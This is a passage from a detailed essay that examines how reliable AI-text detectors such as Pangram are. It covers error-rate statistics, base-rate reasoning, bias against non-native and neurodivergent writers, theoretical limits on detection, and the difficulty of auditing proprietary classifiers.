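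By the "rule of three", if a detector makes no errors on n texts, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. For the 495 passages in Epoch AI's test, that limit is about 0.6%. A detector that wrongly flags six human texts in every thousand would still have a 5% chance of getting through such a test without an error. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free texts. Pangram now claims about one error in 24,000 documents for version 4, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, and confirming that rate would take about 72,000 error-free texts.

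No outside test of human writing described so far comes close to these numbers. Neither does *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), in which Pangram and GPTZero both classified 200 human texts as human.

| Test | Detectors with no errors | Human texts | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram, GPTZero | 200 | 1.5% |
| Reagle | Pangram | 278 | 1.1% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram, GPTZero | 495 | 0.6% |
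| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 1,992 | 0.15% |

The rule also assumes that the texts are independent. Epoch AI acknowledges that its human passages are not, because each author supplied five. If a detector's mistakes depend mainly on a person's style, a tester learns little more from five passages by one novelist than from one. The test is then effectively a sample of 99 writers, and up to 3% of all writers could be prone to false flags even if none of them appeared in the sample.

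Pangram has published a much larger test of its own, which found no false positives in 25,996 student essays. By the rule of three, that puts the false positive rate below about 0.012%, almost low enough to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000. Bender finds the result suspect because perfect scores in her field usually point to a fault in the experiment, such as test texts that were also in the training data. A detector trained on an essay labeled as human will probably classify it as human again, which doesn't show how it would classify an essay it has never processed. She offers no evidence that this happened, but the same doubt applies to any test built from public datasets, including Jabarian and Imas's.

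Unpublished writing avoids the problem. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, scanned two science fiction novels he wrote years before ChatGPT and never released, along with some recent unpublished posts. Pangram flagged nothing in 80,000 words. He admits that the test covers only one writer, whose style may be easy for the detector to classify.

The best outside evidence for Pangram's false positive rate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), in which Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated how much of the web is AI-written. As a check, they ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 random pages from 2019 to 2021, and it flagged two. That is almost exactly 1 in 10,000, and the true rate for such pages is unlikely to be above about 0.03%. The result is also consistent with the newer claim of one in 24,000, since a detector with that error rate would make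 two or more mistakes in a sample of this size about one time in five.

The study also shows that a detector's error rate on one kind of text may not predict its rate on another. Visokay and colleagues used Open Pangram, the company's downloadable version, for most of their work. They set its cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection. It flagged 4.5% of real English-language web pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of bilingual pages. The errors were concentrated on particular websites, apparently because the sites' page templates triggered the detector. Pangram 4 cleared all of the old pages in the sample that Open Pangram had flagged, so the commercial product doesn't share this weakness.

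The error rate also depends on which labels count as an accusation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) drew on thousands of real application essays for a master's programme in public policy, which a detection company is unlikely to have trained on because they were private. Among essays from 2020 to 2022, Pangram labelled no more than 0.1% as AI. But a "Mixed" verdict also falsely accuses an applicant who wrote the whole essay, and including those verdicts raised the share at least fourteenfold, to between 1.4% and 2.8% depending on the year.

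### The chance that an accusation is right

A false positive rate answers the question of how often a detector flags human writing. An accused writer, and anyone judging the accusation, needs the answer to a different one: how likely a flagged text is to be AI-written. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{b \times s}{b \times s + (1-b) \times f}$$

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of scanned texts that are AI-written), *s* is the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches, and *f* is its false positive rate.

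If 1% of 100,000 texts are AI-written, there are 1,000 AI texts and 99,000 human texts. A detector that catches 90% of AI texts, roughly Pangram's result when models imitated authors, flags 900 of the 1,000. If its false positive rate is 0.6%, it also flags 594 of the human texts. Of the 1,494 flagged texts, 60% are AI-written and people wrote the other 40%. The table gives the chance that a flagged text is AI-written for two base rates and three false positive rates, again with a detector that catches 90% of AI texts.

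| False positive rate | If 1% of the texts are AI | If 20% of the texts are AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Pangram's long-standing claim) | 98.9% | 99.96% |
| 0.6% (the most that Epoch AI's clean result allows) | 60% | 97% |
| 3.8% (Originality.ai in Epoch AI's test) | 19% | 86% |

In the most favourable row, the detector has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flagging a given human text. The chance that a flagged writer is innocent is much higher, about 1 in 92 if 1% of texts are AI-written.

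Pangram's clean result in Epoch AI's test is compatible with both of the first two rows, so where AI writing is rare, that test alone can't show whether a flag is right 99% of the time or 60%. The test on old web pages narrows that range. It suggests a false positive rate of at most 0.03%, and at that rate a flag would still be right about 97% of the time if 1% of texts were AI-written. Such a flag is strong evidence if the accused text resembles those pages and the company hasn't changed the detector since the test. Flags from Originality.ai are much weaker evidence, especially against novelists. At its 10% error rate on fiction, fewer than one flag in ten would be right if 1% of the stories were AI-written.

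The base rate of AI text varies widely between venues. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI text in August 2026. In the same month, Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reported that Pangram had labelled 10 of 310 guest columns in three leading American newspapers as at least 80% AI. If the other 300 were human, a detector with a false positive rate of 3.8% would have flagged about 11 of them by mistake, so ten flags would have been no evidence of AI. At a rate of 0.01%, the expected number of mistakes is 0.03, so error is very unlikely to explain all ten flags.

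For one writer, the base rate has to reflect what people knew about that person before the scan. DeBoer argues that his essay was an unlikely candidate for AI. It contains phrases like "a Lisa Frank sticker crying blood", it earned him two paying subscribers, and he could have dropped the disputed section from a piece that readers already found too long. He concedes that a guilty writer would have every reason to make the same case. Still, a reader who found his argument persuasive might put the prior chance of AI at 1 in 1,000. Even at Pangram's claimed error rate, a flag would then be right only 90% of the time. The prior would be higher for a writer whose output had suddenly tripled.

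These calculations treat every text as either human or AI, but many rules allow some mixing of the two. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in their original form. After light AI editing of a kind many guidelines allow, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. These flags are correct in the sense that a model did change the text, but they would be false accusations at any journal that permits such editing. If one in ten of a journal's honest authors had a model polish the abstract, a detector with a 64% flag rate on such abstracts would flag 6.4% of honest authors, even if it never flagged untouched human writing. That is worse than any row in the table.

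### Testing the same people again and again

A student's risk of being falsely accused grows with each piece of work scanned. Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, cites a calculation by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who took Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 at face value. Students hand in roughly 500 to 1,000 pieces of written work over four years of college. If instructors scanned all of it, 5% to 10% of students would be falsely accused at least once. With the newer claim of one in 24,000, the range would be about 2% to 4%.

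Each applicant in the admissions data submitted five essays, so a false-verdict rate of 2.8% per essay should give about 13% of applicants at least one false "AI" or "Mixed" verdict. Isley and colleagues found 11.9%. For the "AI" label alone, the rate rose from at most 0.1% per essay to between 0.2% and 0.5% per applicant.

Narayanan's estimate assumes that every student runs the same risk with every piece of work. Liam Dugan, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on AI detection, told Requarth that false positives fall disproportionately on people who "just happen to write like AI", while most writers may never get one. Critics have worried most about non-native writers. If errors cluster like this, fewer than 5% to 10% of students would ever be accused, but some of them would be accused several times. An instructor would probably take the second flag as confirmation of the first, even though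 the same writing habits caused both.

DeBoer has published about 1,200 posts since ChatGPT's release, and at an error rate of 0.19%, he expects two or three of them to be falsely flagged. That rate comes from Pangram's *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection*, which describes a test on almost 2,000 documents in early 2024, several versions of the detector ago. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 0.12, and the chance of at least one false flag is about 11%.

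At 15 paragraphs per post, deBoer has written some 18,000, so at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 he would expect "a few passages" to come back as machine-written. The calculation gives 1.8, but it applies a rate for whole documents to paragraphs. The true number could be higher because detectors do worse on short texts. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram wrongly flagged about 2% of reviews with fewer than 50 words, and Whitcomb reads a rate of about 0.02% for texts of 50 to 99 words from Pangram's report on version 4. The number could also be lower, because when somebody scans a full post, the detector judges each paragraph together with its neighbours, so the 18,000 paragraphs aren't separate chances for error. DeBoer's estimate fits better if a hostile reader pastes in his paragraphs one at a time, which he fears people will start doing to essays that pass as a whole.

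### What Requarth took back

Requarth, a science writer who teaches at New York University, at first argued that Pangram was suited only to studying populations. A single article gives a detector much less evidence than a large collection, he said, yet Spero was using the tool to accuse journalists by name. Requarth also cited James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal, who had retested three Journal op-eds from a Pangram-based study. All three verdicts differed from those in the researchers' database. One changed from "mixed" to 100% human, and another from "mixed" to 100% AI.

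On 17 April 2026, after an argument with Spero on social media, Requarth added a correction to the top of his article. After going back to the technical literature and calling independent computer scientists, he now accepted that Pangram is "quite accurate on fully AI-generated text from major models", even in short passages, and that he had been wrong to limit detection to population studies. He developed this view in an essay for Slate, and *Growing AI Scandal With Careers At Stake* (Kirhat, 2026) reposted part of it. In the essay, Jabarian told him that the case against using detectors "doesn't seem to hold anymore".

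The correction was right. If the false positive rate is near 1 in 10,000, a flag on one text is strong evidence even where AI writing is rare, as the top row of the table shows. But the concession covers only text that a model wrote in full, not human drafts with AI edits. It also doesn't change Narayanan's calculation, which already assumed that Pangram's figure was correct.

Later in the summer, after Substack had introduced its scans, Requarth used medicine's distinction between efficacy and effectiveness in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*. A drug's efficacy is how well it works in a controlled trial, and its effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary patients. He considers Pangram efficacious, but its effectiveness is unknown because, as far as he could tell, neither Pangram nor Substack planned to estimate the overall error rate of the scans that readers actually run. Writers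 can dispute individual verdicts, but those disputes don't establish how often the scans are wrong.

Requarth compares Pangram to fingerprint analysis. In one of the better studies, fingerprint examiners made false matches about once in 1,000 comparisons. Courts accept that risk, but a defendant can cross-examine the expert and appeal. A writer accused through a screenshot on social media can do neither. Requarth argues that accuracy tests can't settle how much risk of a false accusation is tolerable under those conditions, because that is a question of values.

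A screenshot also doesn't show how many scans came before it. Suppose someone runs 10,000 human-written posts through a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000. The chance of at least one false flag is 63%. If they publish only that result, their audience sees that a very reliable detector flagged a writer. The unreported scans don't in themselves make the flagged post more likely to be human, but a search that wide mostly covers writers nobody had reason to suspect. The base rate of AI use among them is low, so the flag should count for less than a flag on a post that had already raised doubts.

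Searching one person's archive causes a similar problem. An honest writer with 1,200 posts has an 11% chance of at least one false flag if the detector's error rate is 0.01%, and is almost certain to get one if it is 0.6%. A single Pangram flag is therefore weak evidence that a prolific author uses AI. For this reason, DeBoer wants accusers to investigate a writer's whole body of work, but that helps only if they report the share of texts flagged and not just the worst one.

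Spero did something close to this in February 2026. After a reader accused a Guardian sports journalist of using AI, Spero published Pangram's verdicts on 871 of the journalist's articles over six years, including nine from a two-week period that it classed as fully AI-generated. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of false flags among all 871 articles is about 0.09, so nine independent errors within two weeks are practically impossible. The Guardian called the allegation "preposterous" and said the journalist had written in the same style for 11 years. That defence would be more convincing if Pangram had flagged the older articles too. In the Slate essay, Requarth said he was inclined to believe charts of this kind. They don't rule out a change in the journalist's own style that triggered the detector nine times, but they are far better evidence than a single screenshot.

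Critics of detection select their cases as well. Whitcomb collects complaints about false positives in which the writer never shared the text, or in which the account didn't hold up when others checked it. Widely shared examples can't establish a detector's error rate, whether they show failures or successes. Both sides could make their examples far more informative by stating how many texts they scanned, how they chose them and which version of the detector they used.

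## Are some writers more likely to be misjudged than others?

Dugan believes that false positives cluster on certain writers. If so, a low average rate can hide a high risk for those people. An experiment from early 2023 is the usual evidence that non-native writers of English are one such group.

### The 61% figure

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89. The same tools wrongly flagged about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

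The explanation was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar, which makes their words easier to predict. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false positive rate fell to 12%, even though a model had edited every essay. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

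Pangram objects that this part of the experiment counted model-edited text as human. The objection is fair for the simplified American essays, since flagging those was partly right. But it doesn't explain why AI editing made detectors less likely to flag the TOEFL essays, and it doesn't affect the 61% figure, which comes from essays that no model had edited.

The 61% figure describes seven tools as they were in March 2023, including early versions of GPTZero and Originality.ai but not Pangram. According to GradPilot, a website that compares detectors' error rates, Pangram later tested its own detector on the same essays and reported no false positives. Across four collections of second-language writing, it reported a rate of about 0.032%, or roughly one text in 3,100. That is three times the company's headline rate but far below 61%. But finding no false positives in 91 essays is compatible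 with an error rate of up to 3.3%. The essays have also been online since 2023, so Bender's concern about test texts that were also in the training data applies here too.

### Newer tests by language background

In 2026, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel published a test of four commercial detectors on 40 graduate theses that second-language writers had completed before ChatGPT's release. None of the detectors labelled a thesis as AI. Pangram and Copyleaks scored every thesis at 0% AI, and GPTZero gave none a score above 5%. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker with a built-in AI detector, scored 37 at 0% and marked three as uncertain, as it does with any score between 0% and 20%.

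The researchers also tested 40 papers written entirely by ChatGPT's deep research tool. GPTZero and Copyleaks rated these only 14% AI on average, while Turnitin gave 21 of them 0% and marked the other 19 as uncertain. Pangram rated them 86% AI on average. A detector that labels nearly everything human will rarely flag human writing by mistake, so the clean result on the theses is weak evidence in favour of the first three detectors and better evidence for Pangram.

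The Brussels test found no errors in forty theses, but by the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 7.5%. A thesis also gives a detector thousands of words of formal prose, while Substack readers can scan a comment of little more than 100 words. Chambers and Kelley (2026) note in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that Turnitin's own research found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. The old bias is therefore most likely to persist in short posts by second-language writers, which the Brussels test doesn't cover.

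In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested free, downloadable detectors on far more text, using 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers. The manuscripts came from an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. On those from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. After native speakers had edited the manuscripts, some detectors became more likely to call them AI and others less likely. The author and the argument hadn't changed, so the detectors were responding to style. But Park and colleagues had no native writers for comparison and tested no commercial tools.

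*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared groups of students, using school essays with records of each student's background. Desklib, the best of the four open detectors on these essays, had a recall of 0.77 for students still learning English and 0.85 for other students. The paper defines recall loosely, but it seems to mean the share of human essays that the detector recognised as human. On that reading, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of the learners' essays and 15% of the others. The other three detectors had gaps of two to six points in the same direction. These gaps are much smaller than the one found in 2023, but error rates this high would make a detector unusable for either group.

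Some of the smaller studies can't support an estimate of the false positive rate. In *False Positives in AI Writing Detection* (2026), five of ten genuine essays by Filipino undergraduates were classified as AI-written. Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026), in *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, report that 62% of one author's manuscripts would be flagged, but that figure comes from their own simulation of a detector.

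Detectors don't inevitably misjudge non-native writers more often than native ones. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) cites detectors that another team built for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, with no sign of a penalty for non-native writers. However, their developers could train them on the kind of essay they would receive, whereas a detector on a publishing platform has to judge whatever people post.

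KU Leuven in Belgium uses Turnitin to check for plagiarism but not for AI, because it analysed the AI detector and found it too unreliable, for instance on non-native writers, Lelong reports in the newspaper De Morgen. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), an article from the higher education think tank HEPI, reports that the student ombudsman for England and Wales partly upheld a complaint against a university that had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native writers.

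### Autistic and other neurodivergent writers

People often say that detectors also misjudge neurodivergent writers, such as those with autism or ADHD, but they rarely cite a measurement. Bloomberg attributed the claim to students, academics and AI developers in a 2024 investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector was more likely to flag posts from forums for autistic people. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, one per author, from 13 of these forums and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, and the autism forum posts were shorter on average, so they repeated the test with about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of five posts per thousand.

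The difference is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Perplexity and burstiness were about the same in both groups, so they don't explain it as they did for the TOEFL essays. Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true gap is larger, because some people in the general forums are autistic and some in the autism forums are not, which would shrink the measured difference. That is reasonable, but the two groups also wrote about different subjects, which could have widened the gap just as easily as narrowed it.

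They tested only one detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text by GPT-2. A detector of the same family flagged 93% of the older manuscripts in Park and colleagues' test. The two teams may have set their cut-offs differently, but the contrast suggests that the kind of text affects this detector's results far more than whether a Reddit user is autistic.

The school essays that Basu and colleagues used are labelled by whether the student had a disability, but not by which one. If recall is read the same way, Desklib recognised 81% of the human essays by students with a disability and 84% of the rest. Another detector had a much larger gap in the same direction, while a third did better on essays by students with a disability. Neither study included a current commercial detector, so the claim about neurodivergent writers remains plausible but largely untested.

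### A limit on every detector

A better detector can remove such gaps only if a group's writing really differs from machine text. The standard measure of that difference is the total variation distance. Imagine a list of all possible texts. Each text *x* has a probability *H*(*x*) that a member of the group would write it and a probability *M*(*x*) that a language model would. The distance is half the sum of the differences:

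$$\text{TV}(H, M) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |H(x) - M(x)|$$

It is 0 if both sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

The distance also has a second meaning, which is the useful one here. Choose any collection of texts, add up the model's probabilities of producing them and subtract the group's. No collection gives a result larger than the total variation distance. A detector defines one such collection, namely the texts it flags. The model's total for that collection is the detection rate, and the group's total is the false positive rate. For any detector, therefore:

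$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate} \leq \text{TV}(H, M)$$

If a group's writing is at a distance of 0.3 from machine text, a detector that catches 95% of machine text must wrongly flag at least 65% of the group's writing. At that distance, a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of the group's writing can catch at most 31% of machine text.

To see where the errors come from, suppose there are only three kinds of text, and a detector can tell which kind a text is but nothing more.

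| Kind of text | Share of the model's texts | Share of the group's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 20% |
| In between | 30% | 30% |
| Unusual | 20% | 50% |

The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. A detector that flags only plain texts catches half of the model's texts and wrongly flags a fifth of the group's. To catch 95% of the model's texts, it has to flag all the plain texts, all the in-between ones and three quarters of the unusual ones. It then wrongly flags 87.5% of the group's texts, well above the minimum of 65%.

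Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used this distance in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* to argue that detection could become harder as language models improve. Given one machine text and one human text chosen at random, even the best possible detector gives the machine text the higher score with a probability of at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the distance. At a distance of 0.3, that limit is 75.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The human texts can all come from one person or group, and someone could train a model to imitate that person or group.

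A month later, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but replied that a detector can use several texts from the same source, which contain more evidence than one. In the toy example, the distance grows from 0.3 for one text to 0.39 for two, 0.76 for ten and about 0.96 for thirty. With ten texts, a detector that catches 95% of machine sources must wrongly flag at least 19% of the group's members. With thirty, the bound no longer forces any false positives. The number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance requires about four times as many.

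Longer texts help for the same reason, so short posts are hard to judge whoever writes them. The Decoder reports that Originality.ai often rejected texts under 50 words in Jabarian and Imas's test. The simplest version of the result assumes that the texts are independent and all come from one source. A newsletter writer who uses a model for only some posts breaks that assumption, and a reader who doubts one 150-word note has only that note to test.

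### Does the limit matter in practice?

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the bound to identifiable groups, such as students writing in a second language. If a tenth of all students write within a distance of 0.05 of machine text, a detector that catches 80% of machine text must wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' work, and therefore at least 7.5% of all students' work. If a university promises every student a false positive rate of at most 1%, the detection rate is limited by the student whose writing is closest to machine text. At a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch no more than 6% of machine text. Garland concludes that better engineering can't solve this, because the cause is the diversity of the students.

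The mathematics is sound, but the same bound also lets us calculate a minimum distance from a detector's measured performance. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram caught at least 97% of the AI passages and flagged none of the human ones, so the distance between those two sets of writing must be at least about 0.97, sampling error aside. The old web pages that Pangram 4 judged allow a similar calculation. If the false positive rate there is at most 0.03% and the detector catches 80% of comparable machine text, no more than 0.04% of the pages can come from writers whose text is within a distance of 0.05 of that machine text, compared with 10% in Garland's example.

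Garland calls these numbers illustrative and grants that nobody has measured the real ones. He also accepts that the bound sets no useful limit for any group whose writing a classifier can easily tell apart from AI text. He cites the 61% from the TOEFL essays to show that his values are realistic, but that figure is poor evidence of overlap because those detectors relied mostly on predictability and ignored much else in the essays. Schnell explains that a crude score can lose some of the separation between two sources but can't create any. If Pangram really clears all 91 essays and also catches AI essays on the same questions, the 2023 detectors failed because of their method, not because the texts were indistinguishable.

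The limit is more likely to matter where a task leaves little room for style. Garland's example is a 500-word summary of a set article, which pushes students and models towards the same sentences. A detector with a low average error rate may still misjudge such texts, or the rare writer whose prose is very close to a model's. Checking this requires tests on each group and each kind of text, which Garland recommends that universities run before they adopt a detector. To confirm an error rate below 1% for one group, they would need about 300 human texts from that group with no false flags.

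### When people start to write like models

People's writing can also become more like machine text. According to Lelong, all the human texts in Pangram's training data are from before ChatGPT's launch. Thomas Winters, who teaches AI at KU Leuven, told the newspaper that constructions like "not X, but Y" have become more common in people's own language since the launch. This is his observation rather than a measurement, but it fits the rise in such phrases across the web.

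Park and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Professional editing changed the detectors' scores less in manuscripts from 2023 to 2025 than in older ones. For the detector most sensitive to editing, the average change shrank by about three quarters. Park and colleagues suggest that recent writing already resembles the style that the detectors learned to recognise. But the data are also consistent with more authors having a model polish the manuscript before they sent it to the editor, in which case their own style may not have changed at all.

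Nearly all the tests with low false positive rates used writing from before 2023, because it is hard to be sure that later writing is human. Their results are therefore a better guide to people whose style formed before then than to a 16-year-old who was 12 when ChatGPT appeared and has read its prose at school ever since. If such students write more like a model, a detector trained on older human texts may flag them more often, and tests on older texts can't show this. Developers can't solve the problem simply by adding recent web pages to the human examples in the training data, because many of those pages are AI-written.

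Researchers can still collect new human text from people who write under supervision, for example in an exam hall without devices. Testing detectors on a large collection of this text, renewed every year and labelled by age and first language, would show whether false positives are rising and for whom. The results would apply less well to newsletters, because people write differently when they have an hour and no chance to revise.

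## Why are these classifiers hard to audit?

Outsiders can't see most of what they would need to audit a detector, that is, to check whether it performs as its maker says. Testing it on writing done under supervision, collected each year, would show how often it errs, but not why it flagged a particular essay or whether that verdict was wrong.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in algorithms. The owner may keep an algorithm secret, the people it affects may lack the technical training to understand it, or its computation may be so large and so unlike human reasoning that even its makers can't follow it. All three apply to AI text detectors, and publishing the code would end only the secrecy. Auditors also face two problems that Burrell's categories don't cover. Companies keep replacing the detectors, and often only the writer knows how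 a text was produced.

### Secrets and misunderstandings

Jabarian and Imas note that detectors' accuracy claims are hard to verify because the companies rely on proprietary data and methods. An outsider can submit a text to Pangram's commercial detector and get a verdict, but can't download its weights or search its training texts. Some thresholds are public, such as the 80% threshold that Semafor reported for Pangram's "AI" label, but outsiders can't see how many human texts the company tested when choosing it, or how many scored close to it.

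The training texts are the most important information kept from auditors. Max Spero of Pangram has said on a podcast that "we have a corpus of licensed human examples", according to automatic captions quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Max Spero*. Without a list of those examples, nobody outside the company can tell whether a test text was among them. This problem came up after Pangram flagged the 2026 winner of the Commonwealth Prize, a literary award. A Reddit user pointed out that Pangram had cleared earlier winners, which seemed to support the verdict. Another replied that Pangram had "almost definitely" trained on the earlier winners, in which case clearing them proved little, but neither user could check whether it had.

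Even careful people can misread error rates if they lack technical training. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the post that includes the exchange about the prize, was written by the moderator of a small romance book community, who ran one of the best amateur tests of the detector. The post explains a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 as a 1 in 10,000 chance that a flagged text is human. But the false positive rate is the chance that a human text gets flagged, and the chance that a flagged text is human also depends on what share of the tested texts are human. More disclosure by Pangram wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

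### What the makers can't explain

Spero calls Pangram's classifier a black box and says the company doesn't have "a ton of interpretability" into why the classifier makes its predictions, according to The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away*. Pangram's engineers wrote the training procedure, but they can't translate the resulting weights into a rule such as "too many em dashes".

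On 18 June 2026 the company released *Pangram Space*, an interactive project based on version 3.3.2 of the detector. In it, Masrour (2026) describes neural networks like Pangram as often "highly accurate, but mysterious and hard to explain". Visitors can explore the detector's embedding space and watch the network separate human texts from AI ones. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, and texts with similar lists lie close together in the space.

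A map of how a detector groups texts is of limited use to an accused writer. If her essay lies among the AI texts, its position mostly restates the verdict and doesn't identify the writing habits that put it there. An auditor could learn more from the map. If known human texts of one kind, such as legal notices, lay close to the AI region, testers would know to collect more of them.

Pangram also highlights phrases that it considers typical of AI writing. The Decoder describes these as clues, though a writer could easily take them for the reasons behind the verdict. The classifier responds to structural patterns in how a language model organises a document, and Pangram doesn't fully understand those patterns. A writer could replace every highlighted phrase and scan the text again to see whether the score depends on them.

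The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives an example of the same problem with images in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). One heat map marks the parts of a photograph that count as evidence that a dog is a Siberian husky. Another marks the evidence that the same dog is a flute, and the two maps look almost the same. They show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Highlighting a phrase in a text has the same weakness, since the phrase may also be common in press releases written by people.

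### James Taranto's check

The three Wall Street Journal op-eds that James Taranto retested in spring 2026 were among the articles in the newspaper study by University of Maryland researchers and Pangram staff. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, had listed all three as AI-generated. Taranto pasted the articles into Pangram's public website, which allowed four free scans a day, and then looked them up in the researchers' online database. Requarth quotes his results:

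| Writer of the op-ed | Published paper | Researchers' database | Public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum | AI-generated | Mixed | 100% human |
| Spencer | AI-generated | AI-generated | 44% AI, 56% human |
| Saphier | AI-generated | Mixed | 100% AI |

No op-ed received the same verdict in all three places, and Blum's received three different ones. Taranto concluded that the inconsistency was "enough to discredit any accusation based on a Pangram analysis".

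One innocent explanation is a change of version. Russell and colleagues used Pangram 2.0, while the website was probably running some form of Pangram 3 by then. Pangram announced version 3.0 on 5 January 2026 and published a guide to switching two days later, but that doesn't help somebody who compares two results without knowing which version produced each. According to a footnote, the links in the newspaper study now open results from version 3.2, although the study's figures come from 2.0.

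The labels may also make these classifiers hard to audit. Pangram 2.0 could return "Possibly AI" or "Likely AI" for uncertain results. Russell and colleagues counted both as "Mixed", together with articles in which the detector had found separate human and AI passages. A "Mixed" entry could therefore mean that a model wrote part of the article, or that the classification of the whole article was uncertain.

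The text itself may also have differed. The researchers took their op-eds from ProQuest, a newspaper database, while Taranto may have copied his from the Journal's website. A caption or stray metadata can move the boundaries between segments, and deBoer's experiments showed how much those boundaries can affect the result.

In a later version of the paper, the table of examples replaces names with professions and includes only op-eds that versions 2.0 and 3.2 of the detector labelled the same way. Spencer's op-ed no longer appears, which is consistent with the new version having changed its label. Saphier's is still there, labelled AI-generated by both versions, so a switch between them can't explain why the database listed it as "Mixed". The discrepancy may instead come from a different copy of the text or an error in the database.

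Taranto's conclusion is too broad, because a newer version of a detector that corrected an older one's mistakes would also produce conflicting verdicts. But his check does undermine any accusation made without a record of the text, the detector version and the settings, because nobody can repeat the test.

Pangram may also flag op-eds that are entirely human. Russell and colleagues report that it flagged 5 of 5,029 op-eds from before ChatGPT, about one in a thousand. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 45 of the 44,803 op-eds in the study. It flagged about 430 in all, so roughly one flagged op-ed in ten could be entirely human. Because this estimate is based on only five errors, the true share could be a few per cent or more than 20%. Such errors are tolerable in a study of trends, but less so when names are printed beside the labels, as they were in the paper's first version.

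### When only the writer knows

Taranto also asked the three writers. Spencer said he doesn't use AI at all but circulates drafts among friends. Blum said he checks his grammar with ChatGPT but doesn't paste its output into his drafts. Saphier said she had sometimes pasted AI-edited text back in but had since stopped. If this is true, the website was right about Blum and wrong about Spencer, and whether it was right about Saphier depends on how much of her op-ed AI had edited. But Taranto couldn't verify the writers' accounts, so he couldn't confirm whether the website was right about even these three articles.

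Researchers have this problem on a much larger scale. For example, the American Association for Cancer Research ran Pangram on tens of thousands of texts submitted to its journals, from abstracts to peer reviews. Requarth reports that Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, cautioned that "there is no way to verify that flagged manuscripts actually used AI". Russell and colleagues looked for public email addresses for ten frequently flagged reporters and wrote to those who had one, but none replied.

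A second detector is only a partial substitute for knowing how a text was written. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles. It agreed with 490 of Pangram's 500 "human" verdicts but only 392 of the 500 "AI" verdicts. They suspect that the two detectors treat mixed texts differently. Disagreement doesn't show which detector is wrong, and detectors that agree may both be wrong.

### Forty-five forgotten books

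Outsiders can avoid the problem of unknown authorship by testing detectors on texts written before language models existed. They can also pin the detector's version, as Epoch AI did, so that later testers know which version produced each result, and they can publish their data. Russell and colleagues released their code and links to the articles but not the full texts, so anyone repeating the study has to extract the texts again and may end up with slightly different copies. A checksum, a short code computed from a text's exact characters, would at least show that two copies differ.

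The book moderator's test in *Scanning for Pangram errors* shows how much one person can do without access to the detector's workings. The moderator had already scanned many old stories from RoyalRoad, a site for serial fiction, and Pangram had flagged none from before ChatGPT. But those stories were online, so the detector might have been trained on them. In the worst case, it could recognise old texts as human and label everything else AI. It would then do very well on famous old books and fail on any human text it hadn't been trained on.

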